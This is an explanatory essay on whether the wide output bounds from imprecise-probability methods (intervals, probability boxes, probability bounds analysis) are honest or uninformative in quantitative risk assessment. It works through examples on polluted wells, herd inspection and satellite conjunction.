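# Whether wide output bounds from imprecise-probability methods are honest or uninformative

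## What precise distributions, intervals and probability boxes say

Quantitative risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Analysts write a model, such as a formula that converts the concentration of a chemical in drinking water into a dose and the dose into a chance of illness. They usually give each uncertain input a precise distribution, meaning a single probability distribution. Imprecise probability covers methods that use a set or range of probabilities instead. These methods give bounds on the answer, and those bounds can be very wide. Statisticians, risk analysts and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether a very wide bound is an honest report of ignorance or useless.

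A simple example illustrates most of the dispute. Suppose the input is the concentration of a pollutant in a region's wells, which nobody has sampled. The concentration cannot be below 0, and the compound's solubility limits it to 10 micrograms per litre. Nothing else is known about it. One analyst uses a uniform distribution, in which every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Another uses a probability box, in this case a rectangle spanning 0 to 10, and claims only that the true cumulative distribution lies somewhere inside it.

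Both colleagues use the same kind of graph, which plots a cumulative distribution function, F(x). F(x) is the probability that the quantity is x or less, so here F(3) is the share of wells with 3 micrograms or less. The curve starts at 0, never falls, and ends at 1. The uniform distribution is a straight diagonal line. The rectangle runs from 0 to 10 on the horizontal axis and from 0 to 1 on the vertical axis, and it contains the curve of every distribution limited to values from 0 to 10, including the diagonal.

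Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, use this same pair of drawings to set out the disagreement. They trace the diagonal to Laplace, who held that any other choice would express information about the relative likelihood of the values, which the analyst is assumed not to have. Later writers generalised his principle of insufficient reason into the maximum entropy criterion, which picks the distribution that expresses the stated constraints and nothing more. Ferson and his co-authors answer that infinitely many distributions fit between the two limits, and that not knowing the probabilities differs from knowing them to be equal. They concede that users of maximum entropy do not claim the wells really follow the diagonal, but offer it as the best single distribution for expressing ignorance. The two sides still disagree about whether the analyst should supply a single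 distribution at all.

### Variation and ignorance

The wells involve two kinds of uncertainty, which *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) treats as fundamentally distinct. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the world itself, such as the differences between wells. Further study can describe this variation better but cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a quantity, and more evidence could reduce it. A sampling campaign would remove most of the analyst's ignorance about the wells but none of the variation among them. The distinction depends partly on perspective, as Bradley (2019) points out in *Imprecise Probabilities*. For a family that drinks from one particular well, the concentration is a fixed number they don't know, so their uncertainty is epistemic.

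Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin, in *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability*, use body weight to illustrate the difference between variation and ignorance. People of a given age and sex differ in weight, and a normal distribution (the bell curve) can describe the differences. The mean of that distribution is a fixed number that the assessor does not know. The assessor can express this ignorance with a precise distribution over the possible means, as a Bayesian would, or with an interval, which gives two endpoints for the mean without stating which values between them are more likely. The assessor can also use several distributions over the mean at once.

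When the inputs have precise distributions, analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The results approximate the distribution of the output.

### Reading a probability box

If the assessor gives an interval for the mean weight, every mean in the interval produces its own cumulative curve for body weight. Two outer curves enclose them all. Those two curves form a probability box, or p-box: a lower and an upper curve between which an unknown cumulative distribution must lie. With L for the lower curve and U for the upper, the definition is

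L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x.

Going straight up from a value on the graph's horizontal axis gives bounds on the probability of that value or less. Going across from a probability on the vertical axis gives bounds on the value at that probability. In a p-box from Ferson (2007), *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty*, the chance that the quantity is 15 or less lies between 0 and 25%, and its 95th percentile, the value it stays at or below 95% of the time, lies between 40 and 70. The edges are easy to mix up because the upper curve, which marks the highest probabilities, is also the left edge of the box, which marks the lowest values.

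A precise distribution is a p-box whose two curves coincide. An interval is a p-box too, namely the rectangle from the wells, and Ferson labels his own rectangle "Not a uniform distribution". Most p-boxes fall somewhere between these extremes, and a little extra knowledge about the wells shows how. Suppose the analyst learns that the mean concentration is exactly 2. How large a share of wells could then have 1 microgram or less? To make the share as large as possible, put all of those wells at exactly 1 and all the others at the maximum, 10. If p is the share at 1, the mean requires

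p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 2,

which gives p = 8/9. With any larger share, the remaining wells could not pull the mean back up to 2. The general formula, which Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya derive this way, is U(x) = (max − mean)/(max − x) for values below the mean. The mirror-image argument gives L(x) = (x − mean)/(x − min) for values above it. At 9 micrograms that lower curve stands at 7/9, so at most 2/9 of the wells, about 22%, can exceed 9.

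| Question about the wells | Uniform distribution | Only 0 and 10 known | Mean of 2 also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with 3 or less | 30% | 0 to 100% | 33% to 100% |
| Share above 9 | 10% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 22% |
| 95th percentile | 9.5 | 0 to 10 | 1.6 to 10 |

The entries that run from 0 to 100% are vacuous bounds, which exclude nothing. The rectangle as a whole is not quite vacuous, since it rules out a well with 12 micrograms. The bounds in the last column are best-possible, meaning that any narrower bounds would exclude a case that the stated information allows. The uniform distribution has a mean of 5, so an analyst who learns that the mean is 2 must replace it with another distribution.

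Every p-box encloses a credal set, which is the set of all probability distributions that the analyst has not ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the credal set to a committee in which each member holds one exact distribution and the committee as a whole represents the analyst's beliefs. The p-box is simpler than the credal set but looser, because it can also contain distributions that the analyst has ruled out. In the last column of the table, for example, the credal set contains only distributions with a mean of 2, but the p-box also includes its own left edge, a distribution with a mean of about 0.2.

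Probability bounds analysis is calculation with p-boxes. Its output bounds contain the true answer whenever the model and the input bounds are right.

### Three things people call a range

An analyst who gives "between 0 and 10 micrograms" as the range for a quantity claims that every well falls within that range, without saying where.

"Between 0 and 22% of wells exceed 9 micrograms" is a range for a probability. Such a range can mean that there is an exact figure the analyst does not know, as with the wells, where a survey would settle it. It can also mean that there is no exact figure to find, because the evidence does not determine what anyone ought to believe. Peter Walley, the statistician whose 1991 book gave imprecise probability its name, insisted on distinguishing these cases. Raices Cruz and colleagues note that a wide range may indicate weak knowledge, but that experts sometimes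 give bounds just because they are easier to state than a single number.

A credible interval commits the analyst to far more than a plain interval does, because it comes from one precise distribution. A Bayesian who adopts the uniform distribution for the wells can cut 5% of the probability off each end and report a 90% credible interval of 0.5 to 9.5 micrograms. This looks similar to the plain interval of 0 to 10, but the Bayesian has also asserted that exactly 10% of the wells exceed 9 micrograms and exactly half exceed 5, and can give a figure for any other threshold. The analyst with the plain interval has asserted none of this. The credible interval also allows a 10% chance that the value lies outside it, while the plain interval allows none.

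Greenland (2004), in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, distinguishes Bayesian intervals from confidence intervals. A Bayesian interval describes how an observer should bet, given the model and the data. A confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value at a stated rate if the study were repeated many times and every assumption were correct.

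### Events that happen once

Some questions, such as whether a particular dam will fail this year or whether AI will cause a global catastrophe this century, concern a single event rather than a population of wells. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that it happens. The cumulative curve of X jumps to 1 − p at X = 0, stays flat, and jumps to 1 at X = 1. Only the height of the flat stretch is uncertain, so the p-box reduces to an interval for p. Complete ignorance is the vacuous interval from 0 to 1.

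Walley defined bounds on a probability in terms of prices, so they can apply even to events that will never repeat. The lower probability of an event is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The upper probability is the least for which the same person would sell such a ticket. Someone who would buy at 0.1 and sell at 0.4 has a probability range of 0.1 to 0.4 and declines to trade at prices in between. The Bayesian tradition from Bruno de Finetti requires the two prices to be equal, which reduces the range to a single number.

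A Bayesian who is unsure about p can hold a distribution over it, but the probability they give a single event is the mean of that distribution. In an urn problem that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, 30 of 90 marbles are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. An imprecise probabilist gives the chance of drawing blue as 0 to 2/3. A Bayesian who finds every possible number of blue marbles equally likely averages over them and gets 1/3. Another Bayesian, who suspects that the 60 are either all blue or all yellow, with even odds, also gets 1/3. The two Bayesians should therefore accept the same bets on one draw, even though they hold very different opinions about the urn.

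If someone returns the marble to the urn and draws again, however, the probability of two blues is about 15% for the first Bayesian and 22% for the second. So the spread of a distribution over p matters for repeated trials, and for how fast a person should learn from them, but not for the probability of an event that can happen only once.

Mistaking a credible interval for a pair of bounds matters most here. An analyst might describe the dam's failure probability with a beta distribution, a common family of curves on the numbers from 0 to 1, with parameters 2 and 18. Its mean is 10%, and its 90% credible interval runs from about 2% to 23%. If asked for the probability that the dam fails, this analyst would answer 10%, whereas an analyst who has only the bounds 2% and 23% couldn't give a single probability.

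### The two camps

The case for bounds goes back at least to George Boole's *Laws of Thought* (1854). According to Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, Boole rejected the assumption of uniformity outright. He also doubted that the strength of an expectation, as a feeling, was "capable of being referred to any numerical standard". Several people developed the modern methods independently more than a century later. Ferson and colleagues credit Walley and Terrence Fine in 1982, Robert Williamson in 1989 and Daniel Berleant in 1993 with essentially the same idea. In 1990 Williamson and Tom Downs published algorithms for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing quantities whose cumulative curves are known only within bounds. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* supplied the general theory a year later.

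Scott Ferson and Lev Ginzburg, working at Applied Biomathematics and the ecology department at Stony Brook, brought the approach into practical risk analysis. In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (1996), they recommended interval methods for ignorance and probability theory for variation. Ferson also described the limits of simulation for risk analysts in *What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* (1996).

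Bayesian statisticians take the opposing view and use probability for both kinds of uncertainty. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) declared probability the only satisfactory description of uncertainty and challenged his opponents to name anything their methods did better. His examples came from fuzzy logic and belief functions, two alternatives to probability that researchers then wanted to build into expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment. Walley (1996) also considered methods for expert systems and emphasized his own theory of lower and upper bounds.

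At a workshop in Albuquerque in August 2002, the camps addressed the same "challenge problems", set by the organisers. In some, the solver knows only that a parameter lies in an interval and must predict how a system behaves. Ferson and Janos Hajagos used p-boxes. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argued that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that the problems did not represent what experts can realistically supply. Their method does allow for imprecision in experts' statements, which it represents with a probability model.

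In a 2004 commentary, Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, attacked the method that Minh Ha-Duong, Elizabeth Casman and Granger Morgan had used to bound the lung cancer deaths due to poorly understood causes. His criticism was not aimed at p-boxes. He preferred a full probability model, but he called it an open question whether people could reason soundly under uncertainty without one.

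Since 2019 the European Food Safety Authority has asked its assessors to try to express epistemic uncertainty as a subjective probability, and it accepts either a precise or a bounded one.

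## How ignorance about inputs becomes width in the output

An analyst who has a p-box for each input still has to propagate the p-boxes through the model. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation can't do this because a p-box doesn't specify a single distribution to sample from. Probability bounds analysis cuts each p-box into slices, finds the model's lowest and highest output for every combination of slices, and adds up the probabilities. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) sets out the procedure for any model that a computer can run, even if its output can't be written as a formula.

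### The calculation on a small example

Suppose the analyst of the polluted wells wants to know people's daily dose, which is the concentration multiplied by the litres they drink. The concentration lies between 0 and 10 micrograms per litre, and this time the analyst knows its median, 2, instead of its mean. People drink between 1 and 3 litres a day, with a median of 2.

The first step is to build the p-boxes. A median fixes one point that the true cumulative curve must pass through, since half the wells lie at or below 2 and half at or above it. The upper curve for concentration therefore jumps to 0.5 at 0 and to 1 at 2. The lower curve stays at 0 until 2, jumps to 0.5 there, and reaches 1 only at 10. (With a known mean, the edges are the curved ones derived for the wells earlier.)

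Next, the analyst cuts the probability axis into slices and reads off the interval of values that each slice could contain. The left end of the interval comes from the upper curve at the bottom of the slice, and the right end from the lower curve at the top. Here one cut at 0.5 is enough. The lower half of the concentrations lies in [0, 2] and the upper half in [2, 10]. For water, the halves lie in [1, 2] and [2, 3].

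Each concentration slice is paired with each water-intake slice to form a cell, and the analyst finds the lowest and highest dose in each cell. If concentration and water intake are independent, each cell has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5.

| Concentration | Litres drunk | Dose | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 10 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 20 | 0.25 |
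| 2 to 10 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 30 | 0.25 |

The last step is to add up the cells' probabilities to bound the chance that the dose is at or below a given threshold. For 5 micrograms, only the first cell lies wholly at or below the threshold, so the chance is at least 0.25. All four cells include values of 5 or lower, so the chance could be as high as 1. For 3 micrograms, no cell lies wholly at or below the threshold, but three include values that low, so the chance is between 0 and 0.75. Repeating this for every threshold traces the two curves of the output p-box.

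Curved p-boxes need more slices, and each slice's interval is then a little too wide. Coarse slicing can widen the result but cannot make it exclude the true answer. Fine slicing takes a lot of computation, because the number of cells is the product of the slice counts for all the inputs. Iskandar calculates that 20 inputs with only five slices each would produce about 95 trillion cells.

Ferson and colleagues defend the imprecise-probability method by pointing out that a Monte Carlo analysis with the same input limits would allow the same extreme doses, 0 and 30. The two methods differ in how probable they make the doses within that range, especially in the tails.

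### Ignorance about each input

Some of the output's width comes directly from the inputs. In *Verified computation with probabilities*, Ferson and Siegrist report that someone asked subscribers of Riskanal, a mailing list for risk analysts, what A + B is if A is some value or values between 2 and 4 and B is between 3 and 5. Half of those who replied assumed uniform distributions for both and got a triangular one that peaks at 7 and puts more than two-thirds of the probability between 6.1 and 7.9. The other half added the endpoints and answered [5, 9].

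The triangle requires two assumptions that the question doesn't state: that all values of A and of B are equally likely, and that A and B are independent. Without them, there is no basis for treating middle values of the sum as more likely. The width of the interval answer, 4, is the sum of the widths of A and B. Multiplying positive quantities also multiplies the ratios of their upper to lower limits, so if one quantity is uncertain by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 100, their product is uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

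Loose inputs don't always produce a useless output, though. Ferson and colleagues added four independent quantities. They knew the shape of one distribution but had only ranges for its parameters, knew only the limits and most common value of another, and had six data points for a third. The fourth was exactly uniform. The sum had a mean between 1.4 and 2.3 and could range from about 0.5 to about 3, and they found this surprisingly narrow. But the bounds also allowed extreme sums to be far more probable than a calculation with maximum entropy inputs suggested. (They built the box for the data points from 95% confidence limits, so the result is only as secure as those limits.)

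### Unknown dependence

Precise inputs can also give a wide output if the analyst has no justified view of how they vary together. Take two events, A and B, with exact probabilities a and b. Maurice Fréchet showed in 1935 how to bound their combinations without assuming independence:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

If A happens on 10 days out of 100 and B also happens on 10, the two sets of days may coincide, or they may not overlap at all. So the probability of both lies between 0 and 0.1, and the probability of at least one lies between 0.1 and 0.2. If A and B are independent, the probability of both is 0.01 and the probability of at least one is 0.19.

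The independent answer for "or" is almost the worst case, but for "and" the worst case is ten times the independent answer. This matters for backup systems, where disaster occurs only if every safeguard fails. Adding a third safeguard that also fails with probability 0.1 lowers the independent figure to 0.001 but leaves the upper limit at 0.1. Ferson and Siegrist give the example of backup generators placed side by side, which one flood can disable together, as happened in New Orleans and Fukushima.

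Independence can also be the pessimistic assumption. In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) modelled the inspection of imported animals, where inspectors test a sample to detect infection. They treated infections as independent and called this the worst case. If one sick animal infected the whole herd at once, testing a single animal would be enough.

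When the inputs are quantities rather than events, unknown dependence changes the probabilities of the cells but not the cells themselves. In the dose example, each half of the concentrations and each half of the water intakes must still have a total probability of 0.5, but the analyst can move probability between cells within those limits. If the people with the cleaner wells all drink more than 2 litres, the first cell has probability 0, and the lower bound on the chance of a dose of 5 or less drops from 0.25 to 0. With dependence unknown, that chance can be anywhere from 0 to 1, which is a vacuous bound. But the chance of a dose above 10 lies between 0 and 0.5 whether or not the analyst assumes independence, because both cells that reach above 10 belong to the upper half of the concentrations. With many cells, a computer finds the most extreme allowed probabilities by linear programming,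 a standard method for maximising or minimising a sum under constraints.

Ferson and Siegrist's example has two precise inputs, X and Y, each uniform between 1 and 25. If they are independent, the chance that their sum is 10 or less is between 5 and 6%. If their dependence is unknown, the chance can be anywhere from 0 to one third. It is one third if Y equals 10 − X whenever X is between 1 and 9, because a third of all pairs then sum to exactly 10. It is 0 if Y always equals 26 − X, because every sum is then 26.

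A measured correlation often doesn't settle the matter. Ferson and Siegrist show that knowing the correlation is exactly zero leaves the bounds on this sum almost as wide as knowing nothing about the dependence, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. Knowing that the dependence is positive narrows the bounds more. To get a single output distribution from precise inputs, the analyst generally has to specify the complete dependence with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Repeating a simulation with correlations from −1 to +1 doesn't cover all the possible dependences, since each run uses the same family of copulas.

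### Width that the calculation adds

If x is a number between 0 and 1, x − x is zero, but interval arithmetic subtracts the highest value from the lowest and the lowest from the highest, and returns [−1, 1]. All of this width is an artefact of treating the two appearances of x as separate quantities that could take any pair of values. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, call this lack of restriction on pairings "nondependence" and note that traditional interval calculations assume it.

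Real formulas often repeat variables. Suppose x and y both lie between 1 and 2, and the analyst wants x's share of the total, x/(x + y). Dividing [1, 2] by [2, 4] gives a share between 0.25 and 1. Rewriting the share as 1/(1 + y/x), where each variable appears once, gives the exact range, from one third to two thirds. When no such rewriting exists, the analyst can cut the input into pieces. With x in ten equal pieces, x − x comes out as [−0.1, 0.1]. A third remedy is to run the whole model at each trial point, so that x has the same value everywhere in the formula. Iskandar's procedure does this within each cell, and it avoids the artefact there as long as the search finds the true lowest and highest outputs.

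A recent example comes from probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a model as code containing random choices. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, July 2026) presents a language that also allows coins of unknown bias. In one of the paper's programs, a fair coin selects one of two branches. Both branches then flip the same coin of unknown bias. Heads gives red in either branch, while tails gives green in one and blue in the other. Green scores 10, blue scores −10 and red scores 0. Whatever the bias, green and blue are equally probable, so the expected score is 0 and the correct bounds are [0, 0].

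The fast method returned [−5, 5]. It replaces the unknown chances of heads and of tails with the interval [0, 1] and makes a single pass through the program, ignoring the requirement that the two chances add up to 1. It also evaluates each colour separately, so the coin can have one bias in the calculation for green and another in the one for blue. The method still got each colour's own probability right, at 0 to 0.5 for both green and blue, but introduced the error when it combined them.

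The interval [−5, 5] is an artefact here, but it would be the correct answer if the two branches used two different unknown coins. A reader can't tell from the interval alone whether its width reflects real ignorance.

The language also offers an exact method, which tries every combination of extreme biases. That takes two runs for one unknown coin and about a million for 20. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that computing the tightest bounds is #P-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. They suggest the fast method as a first screening, since its bounds always contain the exact ones.

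### When bounds are best-possible

Output bounds that contain the true answer may still be wider than the stated information requires. Ferson and colleagues, relying on work by Robert Williamson, state that the bounds are best-possible when each variable appears only once in the formula. When variables repeat, the bounds are still guaranteed to contain the answer, but not to be best-possible. In a discussion of the 2011 talk, Ferson still listed repeated quantities as an open research area.

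These bounds are usually the best possible at each threshold taken singly, but no single distribution reaches the limit at every threshold. For the sum of the two uniform quantities, one arrangement raises the chance of a total of 10 or less to a third, but reaching the limit at 20 requires a different arrangement. Many curves that fit inside the output p-box could also never arise.

The bounds are also "best-possible" only relative to the input p-boxes, and a p-box can leave out some of what the analyst knows. The wells' box for a mean of 2, for instance, also contained distributions with other means. Information can also be lost when an analyst combines facts. If the mean and the median are equal, intersecting the box for the mean with the box for the median does not generally give the narrowest bounds, because neither box includes the fact that they are equal.

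### The herd-inspection model

Iskandar's main example, published in June 2026, allows a comparison of these sources of width in one model. He adapted the inspection problem of Troffaes and Gosling, in which a herd of 250 animals arrives at the border and officials test some of them. If any test is positive, they destroy the herd at a cost of 100,000. If every test is negative but an animal is infected, an outbreak follows. The expected loss is

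cost of testing + 100,000 × P(herd destroyed) + outbreak cost × P(infected herd passes).

Iskandar fixed the number of tests at ten, which cost 81,000. Four inputs remained uncertain.

| Input | Information behind the bounds | Distribution in the precise analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an animal is infected | 0.0002 to 0.0032, median 0.0016 | Beta curve with the same limits and median |
| Outbreak cost | 5 to 20 million, mean 10 million | Beta curve with the same limits and mean, standard deviation 2 million |
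| Sensitivity (chance that an infected animal tests positive) | Precise beta distribution, mean 0.85 | Same |
| Specificity (chance that a healthy animal tests negative) | Precise beta distribution, mean 0.90 | Same |

The numbers are illustrative, and some have weak foundations. The limits on the infection chance are the lowest and highest averages of the distributions that Troffaes and Gosling tried in their Bayesian analysis, and those distributions allowed values outside that range. Iskandar says he assumed the median to avoid a vacuous result. The real costs are far larger. Troffaes and Gosling mention that the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak cost the UK government £2.6 billion. The test is also much less specific than in the original model, at 0.90 rather than 0.999, so ten tests on a healthy herd produce at least one false alarm about 65% of the time.

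He cuts each input into 20 slices. The slice of outbreak cost between the 45th and 50th percentiles runs from 5 to 15 million, which shows how loosely three summary numbers constrain any one percentile. In the scenario he works through in detail, the slices of the four inputs combine into 160,000 cells, and he computes the loss at all 16 corners of each. The corners are enough to find the lowest and highest loss in a cell when the loss only rises or only falls as each input increases.

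The eleven scenarios use the same inputs but differ in how those inputs vary together. In the table, "Gaussian" means the dependence is specified as a Gaussian copula, the dependence structure of a multivariate normal distribution. "Unknown" means the bounds cover every possible dependence. The precise analysis cannot cover them all, so it uses a Gaussian copula wherever the bounds leave the dependence within a pair unknown. Losses are in millions.

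| Scenario | Infection and cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the two pairs | Median, precise analysis | Median, upper bound | Chance of loss over 3 million, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | Independent | Independent | 1.434 | 2.912 | 0.477 |
| 2 | Gaussian | Independent | Independent | 1.454 | 2.856 | 0.464 |
| 3 | Unknown | Independent | Independent | 1.425 | 3.024 | 0.502 |
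| 4 | Independent | Gaussian | Independent | 1.393 | 2.912 | 0.475 |
| 5 | Independent | Unknown | Independent | 1.409 | 2.940 | 0.475 |
| 6 | Gaussian | Gaussian | Independent | 1.410 | 2.884 | 0.463 |
| 7 | Gaussian | Unknown | Independent | 1.426 | 2.884 | 0.462 |
| 8 | Unknown | Gaussian | Independent | 1.378 | 3.024 | 0.500 |
| 9 | Unknown | Unknown | Independent | 1.432 | 2.968 | 0.500 |
| 10 | Independent | Gaussian | Unknown | 1.427 | 3.080 | 0.525 |
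| 11 | Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian | 1.418 | 2.912 | 0.477 |

With everything independent, the precise analysis gives a median loss of 1.434 million, and the bounds on the median are 0.308 and 2.912 million. The chance of an expected loss over 3 million is between 0 and 0.477. Both lower bounds are the same throughout.

Small differences in the table mean little. When Iskandar replaced independence between sensitivity and specificity with unknown dependence (scenarios 1 and 5), the upper bound on the chance fell from 0.477 to 0.475. An exact calculation could not lower the bound, because unknown dependence includes independence. The upper bounds on the median are also all multiples of 0.028 million, apparently the spacing of the thresholds he checked.

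Dependence has its largest effect in scenario 10, which leaves open how the infection and cost inputs relate to the test's accuracy. The upper bound on the chance rises to 0.525, from 0.477 with everything independent, or from 0.475 in scenario 4, which is otherwise identical. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because scenario 10 also cuts the precise distributions for sensitivity and specificity into intervals and takes the worst corner of each. Iskandar emphasises that dependence changed the bounds materially, and a rise of five percentage points could matter to an inspector. But about nine-tenths of the final width was there before he relaxed any assumption about dependence, and most of it comes from the individual inputs. None of the eleven scenarios leaves all the dependences unknown at once, so the total effect could be larger. Nor does the result carry over to other models.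 For two uniform inputs whose distributions were known exactly, dependence accounted for all of the width.

The individual inputs also add some width that does not come from ignorance. For example, the right edge of the p-box for outbreak cost, which determines the upper bounds in scenario 1, is a distribution with a mean of about 15.5 million, although the analyst has stated that the mean is 10 million. If the calculation allowed only cost distributions with a mean of 10 million, the worst case would be roughly a two-thirds chance of a 12.5 million outbreak cost and a one-third chance of 5 million. With the other inputs at their worst, the chance of an expected loss over 3 million would then be about a quarter, instead of 0.477.

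An analyst could remove that part of the width without learning anything new about animal disease, so it is a defect of the calculation, like the [−1, 1] for x − x. The rest of the width comes from not knowing the infection rate, the cost of an outbreak or how the inputs vary together, and only evidence or a further assumption can shrink it. The two camps dispute whether an analyst should report this remaining width or replace it with a judgment.

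## The case that wide bounds are the honest answer

The main argument for reporting the remaining width is that it is honest. Ferson, in *Public presentations by Scott Ferson*, a list of his talks, argues that people who want to be trusted should stop pretending, to others and to themselves, that they know more than they do. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The evidence about a poorly known input does not select one probability distribution.
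2. An analyst who picks one anyway gets an answer more precise than the evidence supports.
3. The analyst can find bounds on the input that contain the truth.
4. Calculating with those bounds usually leaves an answer that still excludes something.

Premises 1 and 2 count against precise distributions. Bounds are an improvement only if premises 3 and 4 hold too, so a critic can agree that a uniform distribution is a fiction and still reject the conclusion.

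### What the limits alone imply

The clearest support for the objection that Ferson and colleagues raise against the uniform distribution is that "uniform" gives different answers on different scales.

Suppose the analyst knows only that the pollutant in the wells breaks down with a half-life between 1 and 10 years. A chemist could just as well describe the breakdown by its yearly rate, which is 0.69 divided by the half-life.

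| What the analyst treats as uniform | Chance that the half-life exceeds 5.5 years |
|---|---|
| The half-life | 50% |
| The yearly rate | 9% |
| The logarithm of either | 26% |

The interval doesn't have this problem, because a half-life of 1 to 10 years is the same claim as a decay rate of 0.069 to 0.69 per year.

The disagreement is larger when the limits are orders of magnitude apart. Suppose a failure probability lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10. If all values are equally likely, the average is 5%, and there is a 90% chance that the probability exceeds 1%. If all orders of magnitude are equally likely, the average is 0.9% and that chance is 20%.

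A poll in *What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* shows the same ambiguity in practice. Ferson asked risk analysts for the product of two quantities, A and B, given only their limits. As with the question about A + B, some of the 55 who replied gave each input a uniform distribution, but two gave the product itself one. These answers are incompatible, yet if ignorance of A and of B justifies a uniform distribution for each, ignorance of their product justifies one too.

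Defenders of maximum entropy can cite Edwin Jaynes, the physicist who developed the method, who argued that the symmetries of a problem can single out a scale. An analyst who is as ignorant about the rate as about the half-life should want a distribution that treats them alike. The logarithmic one does, so the answer would be 26%. But this doesn't help with the concentration in the wells, because its lower limit is 0 and a uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale can't extend to 0. Someone who cares about the share of the pollutant that remains after five years could also ask why that share shouldn't be the uniform quantity. The limits don't determine which symmetry matters, so the analyst has to make a judgment about the problem.

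Ferson concedes that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for "a single underlying number". He objects to using one in risk analysis for a quantity that varies, where the answer is supposed to be a frequency. He would therefore object to a uniform distribution for the concentrations across all the wells, but perhaps not for their unknown average. This exception is large because many poorly known inputs are single numbers, but his later work on satellites takes a harder line.

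Not all Bayesians defend the default either. Greenland calls the uniform distribution an extreme choice that is almost never plausible in epidemiology, because background knowledge nearly always favours some values over others. He argues that anyone who appeals to insufficient reason must first show that they have used all of that knowledge. He would build a distribution from the literature instead. So premise 1 holds if it means that the evidence alone doesn't determine a distribution, but a Bayesian like Greenland never claimed that it did. He thinks informed judgment should fill the gap, and others support this position with arguments about coherent betting and accurate forecasting.

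### Ten unknowns with a confident sum

If ten quantities are each known only to lie between 0 and 1, all that follows about their sum is that it lies between 0 and 10. An analyst who also assumes that the quantities are independent and uniformly distributed gets a much sharper result.

| Assumption about the ten quantities | Where 95% of the probability lies | Chance that the sum exceeds 8 |
|---|---|---|
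| Only the limits | Anywhere from 0 to 10 | 0 to 100% |
| Uniform and independent | 3.2 to 6.8 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Uniform, and all ten equal | 0.25 to 9.75 | 20% |

The range of possible sums grows in proportion to the number of quantities, but if the quantities are treated as independent, the spread of their sum grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 such quantities, 95% of the probability falls between about 44 and 56. Adding quantities that the analyst knows nothing about therefore makes the answer more precise relative to the range of possible sums. This example best illustrates premise 2.

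The last row of the table shows that the result is narrow mostly because of the independence assumption. For ten fixed but unknown numbers, independence means that an analyst who learned one of them would learn nothing about the other nine. That is a strong assumption if, say, one team estimated all ten with the same method, because a flaw in the method would push every estimate in the same direction. A careful Bayesian would model this shared error and get a much wider range. If the ten are independent, high values tend to offset low ones, as they do for an insurer with many customers. The example is therefore a criticism of software that assumes independence by default more than of Bayesian analysis.

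Assuming a uniform distribution can mislead even without also assuming that many inputs are independent. In another of Ferson's problems, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and B has a known distribution with a median of 5. A simulation that treats A as uniform gives about a 15% chance that their product is below 1. If A is always 0.2, the chance is 50%, and if A is always 0.3, it is about 2%.

Martin Pilch, of Sandia National Laboratories, which provides technical evidence on the US nuclear stockpile, worked through one of the challenge problems from the Albuquerque workshop. Pilch (2005), in *The Method of Belief Scales as a Means for Dealing with Uncertainty*, concluded that subjective distributions can give results that conflict with the available knowledge and that may understate the danger. (He was recommending a method of his own.)

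### Satellites that look safer when the data get worse

Ferson and two colleagues have since argued that the problem is more fundamental than careless defaults. Their example is two satellites about to pass close to each other. Tracking data give a best estimate, with some error, of how far apart they will be, and they collide if the true distance is less than their combined radius. The standard calculation centers a bell-shaped distribution on the best estimate and adds up the probability within the collision distance.

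*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) analyses a paradox that engineers call probability dilution. Suppose the best estimate is that two objects will miss each other by five times their combined radius.

| Tracking error, in combined radii | Computed chance of collision |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 3.5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 160 | 0.002% |

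Worse tracking data raise the computed risk of a satellite collision up to a point, then lower it, because the probability distribution spreads over a larger region while the area in which the satellites would collide stays the same size. When the tracking error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the computed chance of safety is at least 99.5%, even if the best estimate is a head-on collision. Errors of that size are normal, since satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

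The same calculation would make sense if the orbit itself were random. If two satellites were certain to collide and one fired a faulty thruster in a random direction, a stronger push would make a collision less likely. Recomputing the orbit with worse data does not change the satellite's path, so it does not make a collision less likely.

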